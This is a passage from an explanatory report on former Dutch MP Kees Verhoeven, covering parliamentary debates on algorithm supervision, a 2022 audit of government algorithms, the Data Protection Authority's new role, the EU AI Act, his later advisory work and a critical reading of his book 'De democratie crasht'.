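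Verhoeven replied that the temporary committee on the digital future had asked six supervisors which of them was responsible for algorithms, and four had said they were. Van der Molen similarly said that if everyone is responsible, in the end nobody is. Verhoeven called the problem "invisible squared" because he didn't know where the government's algorithms were or how they worked.

Dekker admitted that the government had no overview of which departments used which algorithms, and he did not believe in making an enormous list. He preferred general principles, such as that an agency must be able to explain a decision to the person it affects. That principle helps people who already suspect that an algorithm was involved but does little for those who don't, and on this point Verhoeven had the better argument.

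He also suggested a more modest body that would test algorithms before they went into use, similar to the Bureau ICT-toetsing, which already reviewed the government's large IT projects. When asked, Dekker said he saw possibilities in existing examples like this, but he did not commit to creating an office.

### What the instruments could have caught

In 2022 the Algemene Rekenkamer examined nine algorithms that government bodies were using. Six did not fully meet its standards, and the three that did were all technically simple. The auditors had chosen the nine for their high risks and large effect on people or businesses, so the results can't be generalized to all government algorithms.

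One of the six was image-recognition software that helps assess whether photos are good enough for identity documents. The national identity data agency (RvIG) had left its development and maintenance to an outside supplier, and the contract contained no clear agreements about the algorithm. The software had become a black box to the agency, which could not check whether it still worked as intended. The agency had not done a data protection impact assessment either. The auditors did not establish that the software treated anyone unfairly, but if the supplier had trained it mainly on photos of light-skinned people, it might have wrongly rejected other people's photos more often.

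An impact analysis would probably have caught this earliest. The agency would have had to ask which photos the supplier had used and test the software on different groups of people. It would also have noticed, while it could still negotiate, that the contract gave it no right to the answers.

Disclosure would have helped less. The agency did not know how the software worked, so it would have had to find out or admit that it couldn't. Journalists or researchers might then have asked questions, but they would still have needed access to the software to find the fault.

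A supervisor with access could have tested the software itself and, if it had the powers Verhoeven wanted, made the agency fix the software or stop using it. The audit office found the black box without new powers, which supports the view that existing bodies could do this work. But the office can only make recommendations, and it found the problem when the software was already in use.

Under a reporting duty, the supervisor could have learned that the system existed. But the agency might not have reported the software, on the grounds that it only supports the assessment and so isn't intrusive. Even if the agency had reported it, registration alone wouldn't have revealed the fault. In this case, at least, Frissen and colleagues were right to prefer an assessment to a register.

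### The supervisor that came

The coalition that took office in January 2022, which again included D66, decided to set up an algorithm supervisor within the Data Protection Authority. It received one million euros for 2023, rising to 3.6 million a year from 2026, according to *Inrichting algoritmetoezicht* (Nas and Ouburg, 2022), a report for the interior ministry on how to organise the new role. Nas and Ouburg roughly estimated that a million euros would pay for six or seven full-time staff.

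Their plans were therefore modest. At least 22 other bodies already supervised some use of algorithms, and the new supervisor would mainly help them work together and share knowledge. It would pass complaints on instead of handling them. Nas and Ouburg did not expect visibly better supervision in the first year, and most of the later extensions they proposed would need new policy rules or legislation. A compulsory algorithm register and compulsory human rights assessments were still options for future laws. The government opened a public register in December 2022, but agencies were not legally required to use it.

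Critics complained that the new supervisor was only a centre of expertise. Verhoeven had wanted a supervisor with the power to correct algorithms, and the new role did lack that power. But the Authority as a whole could already act against algorithms that broke privacy law. In December 2021 it had fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros for unlawful and discriminatory data processing in childcare benefits. From 2023 it also received a separate 2.6 million euros a year to supervise the government's use of personal data in algorithms.

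According to Nas and Ouburg, the decision to set up a supervisor quickly was a direct result of the outcry over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. They add that the scandal led to many motions in the House. Verhoeven had asked for a watchdog before the scandal reached its height, and he kept the subject on the agenda. But the documents connect motion 610 to the 2019 study, not to the 2022 decision.

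The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is closer to what he had asked for. Public bodies will have to assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they use it, and register it in a European database. Supervisors will be able to demand information and have unsafe systems withdrawn. The act also covers companies, as *Techvisie 2.0* proposed. But it generally does not apply to simple programs that follow rules written by people. Seven of the nine algorithms in the 2022 audit were technically simple, and the auditors warned that such algorithms can affect people just as much as complex ones.

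In November 2024 the Data Protection Authority and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure (RDI) advised the Dutch government to divide supervision of the act among existing regulators, with the two bodies coordinating. The Netherlands then missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing its supervisors. The EU has also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). Until then, supervision of the Dutch government's algorithms depends largely on privacy law and the separate regulators, much like the arrangement Dekker defended in 2020.

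## What has he done and written since leaving parliament in 2021?

Verhoeven did not stand in the election of March 2021. Since then he has worked as a consultant and adviser, partly for the digital industry. He has also written a book about why politicians handle digital technology so badly, drawing on his years in the House.

### Leaving the House

Verhoeven is listed as present at the last sitting of the old House on 30 March 2021 (Tweede Kamer, 2021), and his membership ended the next day. The King made him a Knight in the Order of Orange-Nassau. The Tweede Kamer's record of the farewell session shows that at least eight other departing members received the same honour, so he probably received it for long service rather than for his work on technology.

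Verhoeven said he left because it was time to stop after more than ten years. In a parting interview, Innovation Origins' *Dutch MP Kees Verhoeven* (2021), he said he was easy to replace and that politicians had become more aware of what technology does to society. But he was uneasy that Buitenweg, Middendorp and two other members who knew the subject were also leaving.

He may have been harder to replace than he said. Before the election of November 2023, a columnist in the IT magazine Computable wrote that D66 once had a staff member who worked full-time on helping its members with IT questions. That person had since left, and the columnist couldn't remember the name of Verhoeven's successor. He wrote that parties usually give IT to new members, who move on to something better if they do well. He also thought the new committee on digital affairs was largely a waste of time, because other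 members already handled every important subject that involved IT.

Verhoeven had a different explanation for the lack of attention. He told Innovation Origins that digitalisation was as big a subject as sustainability, but that it was complicated and nobody was fully in charge of it. The government owns most Dutch roads and can decide what to do with them, whereas digital infrastructure involves many private companies and crosses borders. He was still calling for a minister for digital affairs, who should deal with questions such as the introduction of 5G, which affects international relations as well as technology, and leave iPads in classrooms to others. He also wanted the House to debate digitalisation every year, as it does the budget.

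He said he was no techie. He was a geographer who didn't know the workings of many of these technologies, so he gathered people around him who did. He thought it more important for a politician to understand how a technology affects power and values than how it works.

### Work for industry and for himself

On 1 August 2021 Verhoeven became an adviser to two trade associations, the Dutch Data Center Association and the Fiber Carrier Association, on sustainability and strengthening the country's digital infrastructure. Computable reported that the appointment gave the associations important access to politicians in The Hague. The Netherlands had no cooling-off period for former members of the House, so he was free to take the job.

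In 2015, Verhoeven said that a lobbyist defends one interest while a politician has to weigh several. Four months after leaving parliament, he was advising one interest, the industry that supplies cables and data centres. His main dispute in the House had been with platforms such as Google and Facebook, not with this industry. But large platforms are also important customers of the industry, so the two can't be separated completely.

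He also has his own firm, Bureau Digitale Zaken ("digital affairs office"). According to Computable, by January 2023 he was advising companies and public bodies on digital issues and giving lectures, training and workshops.

Verhoeven also chairs the advisory board of the KNVI, the Dutch association for IT and information management professionals, and belongs to the core team of the Online Trust Coalition, according to ONE Conference. More than twenty organisations from government, business and science formed the coalition in September 2020, on the initiative of the economics ministry and the public-private project Partnering Trust, according to the manifesto of the Online Trust Coalition (2020). The coalition deals with cloud services, where customers keep their data and software on someone else's computers and cannot easily check how safe this is.

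Under the coalition's approach, set out in Online Trust Coalitie's *De bestuurder in control* (2024), an organisation identifies its risks and chooses recognised security standards to manage them. Internal and external auditors then check the measures regularly, and the organisation reports the results to its supervisory board, customers and regulators. This is milder than the algorithm watchdog Verhoeven wanted as an MP, since the organisation itself arranges most of the checking. The industry is also closely involved, as another member of the core team, Michiel Steltman, is the director of DINL, the umbrella body for Dutch providers of digital infrastructure (ONE Conference's *Michiel Steltman*).

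It is unclear which of these roles Verhoeven still holds in 2026. The conference profile is undated, but it was online in August 2025 and mentions his book, so it is from 2023 or later. It leaves out the two trade associations, which may mean he had stopped advising them.

### The argument of his book

In *De democratie crasht* ("Democracy is crashing", 2023), Verhoeven mainly argues that digitalisation has a grip on politicians, who have no control over it. He had long wondered whether they handled it so clumsily because it was too technical, too international or just too dull. In the book, he blames an "insane interplay" between two kinds of pressure.

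One comes from outside, where technology companies and foreign powers, which he considers inseparable, use digital means to gain influence over Dutch society. The other comes from politicians themselves, who behave more extremely and make life harder for each other. As a result, the cabinet and the House find it harder to make decisions, and they choose solutions that cause new and often bigger problems, which get citizens into trouble and make the next decision even harder.

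In the book he describes three "system errors" in Dutch politics. The slides for his lecture *De democratie crasht!* (Verhoeven, 2023) summarise them as an urge to control, an urge to score and a compulsion to work. The urge to control leads governments to collect data and use algorithms because they believe they can manage everything, until the state mostly monitors its citizens. Members who feel the urge to score use social media to stay visible, and politics comes to revolve around publicity. The compulsion to work comes from emails, group chats and notifications, which keep politicians available day and night.

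Thinking errors make this worse. Verhoeven relies on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). A tired politician with a phone full of messages will mostly use System 1. He may underestimate how long a project will take, or judge by the information in front of him without asking what is missing. People also turn events into neat stories afterwards and follow the group or whoever seems to have authority.

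In the lecture he also used a distinction that *iOverheid*, a 2011 report by the government's scientific advisory council (WRR), draws between values that drive a decision forward and values that hold it in check. If ministers link police and benefits records to find fraud, for example, the benefit is concrete and soon visible because officials will catch someone, but the harm to privacy is abstract, comes later and affects people nobody can name yet. This helps to explain why privacy loses out so often, even when no minister opposes it.

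But on his slides he also assigns the driving values to System 1 and the checking values to System 2, which is too simple. Many people who voted against the intelligence act in 2018 probably had a gut feeling about being watched, and a security service can argue for more powers slowly and carefully.

### The coronavirus app

Verhoeven illustrates his argument with decisions on digital technology from his time in the House. *Mijnwerkers & dataminers* (2023), Laura de Vries's review of the book for *Idee*, mentions a security chief who threatened to dismiss staff if they asked again about the legal basis for their work. It also mentions the first attempt at a coronavirus app, which Verhoeven presents as a product of the mistaken belief that technology can solve social problems.

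The app is a good test of his theory because the events are well documented. The health minister, Hugo de Jonge, announced the plan on 7 April 2020. Developers had only the Easter weekend to submit proposals. The public test took place the following weekend, and none of the apps passed.

All three urges could have played a part. The ministry wanted to control the virus with data, made the test a public event, and set deadlines that required people to work through a holiday. The thinking errors fit too. The plan to build a safe app in a few weeks was optimistic. The attention on the apps also made it easy to overlook that most people couldn't yet get a coronavirus test, so a warning would have been of limited use to them.

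Yet the same case also counts against his argument. Hospitals were full, and ministers would have been in a hurry even without smartphones or social media. The public test was useful, because outside experts found serious faults within days, including a leak of personal data in one app. Publicity probably made the first attempt worse, but it also helped end it quickly, and the ministry then started again and built a better app.

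SyRI, the fraud detection system, had the opposite problem, operating for years with little political attention until a court stopped it. Verhoeven's theory can explain both cases if members chase publicity and therefore ignore subjects that don't bring any. But it is hard to test because it fits both too much attention and too little.

### Is digitalisation really the cause?

Verhoeven illustrates the decline of the House with the number of motions its members submitted, which rose from 577 in 1981 to more than 4,500 in 2019. He thinks many of the additional motions are for show, and that members do less to improve the content of bills.

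The rise is too large for the growing number of parties to explain. Ten parties won seats in 1981 and thirteen in 2017, but the number of motions per party still rose about sixfold. However, 1981 was an election year with a long cabinet formation, so the House may have submitted fewer motions than usual. More importantly, comparing only two years doesn't show when the increase happened. If much of it came before social media, they can't have caused that part. A count of motions also doesn't show whether members were amending bills less.

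The urge to score may be older than the technology he blames. In her farewell speech to Nevin Özütok of GroenLinks, Arib recalled that Özütok had first left the House fifteen years earlier, disappointed by its breathlessness and urge to score (Tweede Kamer). That was around 2006, before smartphones were common and Dutch politicians used Twitter.

The same session also offers some support for him. Arib quoted Bram van Ojik, also of GroenLinks, who first sat in the House in 1993 and thought the pace of politics had changed most. Journalists once asked him for his party's position on a sixteen-page letter about a military mission as soon as it came out. He said he had only reached page two, and a report soon followed that GroenLinks was divided again. But Van Ojik didn't think everything used to be better. He thought the opposition had become stronger relative to the government.

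Verhoeven lists many causes that have little to do with technology. Since the 1980s, governments have handed public tasks to separate agencies and private companies, which makes those tasks harder for the House to check. Decisions have also moved to international bodies, or to municipalities, which took over youth care in 2015. Mark Rutte's cabinets made eleven agreements with outside organisations, and about eighty organisations took part in the climate agreement alone. In the benefits scandal the cabinet did not always give the House the full information the constitution requires. Courts have also limited what politicians can decide, for instance on greenhouse gas emissions.

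Verhoeven could reply that these changes weakened the House and that digitalisation then stopped it from responding well. That claim is more modest and more plausible, but it does not fit the publisher's description of digitalisation as the silent killer of the rule of law (Verhoeven, *De democratie crasht*). He came closer to the modest claim in the lecture, where he named globalisation and liberalisation alongside digitalisation and said the real crisis was one of decision-making.

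Conspiracy theories raise a similar problem. In 2021 Verhoeven told Innovation Origins that everyone had a relative who believed in one because of a flood of disinformation. Thijs van Aken, writing in the same issue of Idee as De Vries, cites research that found no direct causal link between using social media and believing such theories. It found that social media mainly strengthened the belief in people already inclined to it. Van Aken attributes that inclination largely to insecurity, caused among other things by inequality and temporary work. If he is right, regulating platforms would reduce the spread of disinformation, but much of the inclination to believe it would remain.

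### The remedies and how a reviewer saw them

In his eighth chapter, Verhoeven sets out five conditions for a healthy democracy and careful decisions, and in his ninth he makes proposals for a safer internet and a better digital society. He emphasises changing behaviour, although he admits that this often fails even when people want to change. As a member of parliament, he saw what he should do differently but still found it hard to do.

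De Vries's proposals include a ban on smartphones in the debating chamber and a House-compiled list of common thinking errors. He also wants to tax income from digital technology, break up companies with too much market power, and give the largest technology companies vital status. The Netherlands uses that label for services such as electricity and drinking water, whose failure would disrupt society.

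These last proposals go further than his position in 2019, when he thought a digital tax treated only the symptoms and told the VVD that breaking up companies was not a goal in itself.

De Vries works for the Mr. Hans van Mierlo Stichting, the D66 think tank that publishes *Idee*, so her review comes from Verhoeven's own political circle, but it is critical. She thought his anecdotes mostly confirmed what people already knew about politicians' poor grasp of digital matters. She found the link between thinking errors and political decisions awkward and thought it distracted from his structural proposals. She also doubted that banning phones would solve any structural problem.

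She is probably right about the collection of thinking errors, since Kahneman himself doubted that knowing about such errors does much to prevent them. The case for the phone ban is stronger. A member who ignores his phone, or submits fewer motions, loses attention to colleagues who carry on as before, so no member has much reason to go first. A rule for everyone removes that disadvantage, at least during debates.

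Her deeper objection comes from *Doe zelf normaal* (2023), a book by Maxim Februari that she reviewed alongside Verhoeven's. Februari argues that technology is changing the law itself, because rules in software can be almost impossible to break, even when breaking them would be right. His example is the supermarket trolley with a sensor that keeps it on the premises. During Hurricane Katrina, people used ordinary trolleys to flee. He also argues that supervisors who check one application at a time will miss the combined effect of many.

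This is a serious problem for Verhoeven, because his watchdog would have checked algorithms largely one by one. De Vries acknowledged that she had no answer to the problem Februari raises either. But Februari goes too far when he writes that the old government has in effect been replaced, since an ordinary court stopped SyRI by applying an ordinary human rights treaty.

### Artificial intelligence after 2021

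In his lecture on 28 June 2023, Verhoeven used one slide to pair three technologies with the expectations of their time. He linked the internet of the late 1980s to a "new economy" and the end of history, and social media to the Arab Spring and the hope of closing the gap between citizens and politicians. For AI, he contrasted the opportunities with "fundamental and existential risks".

The word "existential" on a slide is too little to show that he had become more worried about AI since *Techvisie 2.0*, where he had described machines that surpass people in everything as purely theoretical. It shows even less about what he thinks of AI in 2026. He did not explain the word on the slides, and he could have meant a threat to humanity or a threat to democracy, which was the subject of the lecture. The term was also in the news, as hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed a statement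 a month earlier comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.
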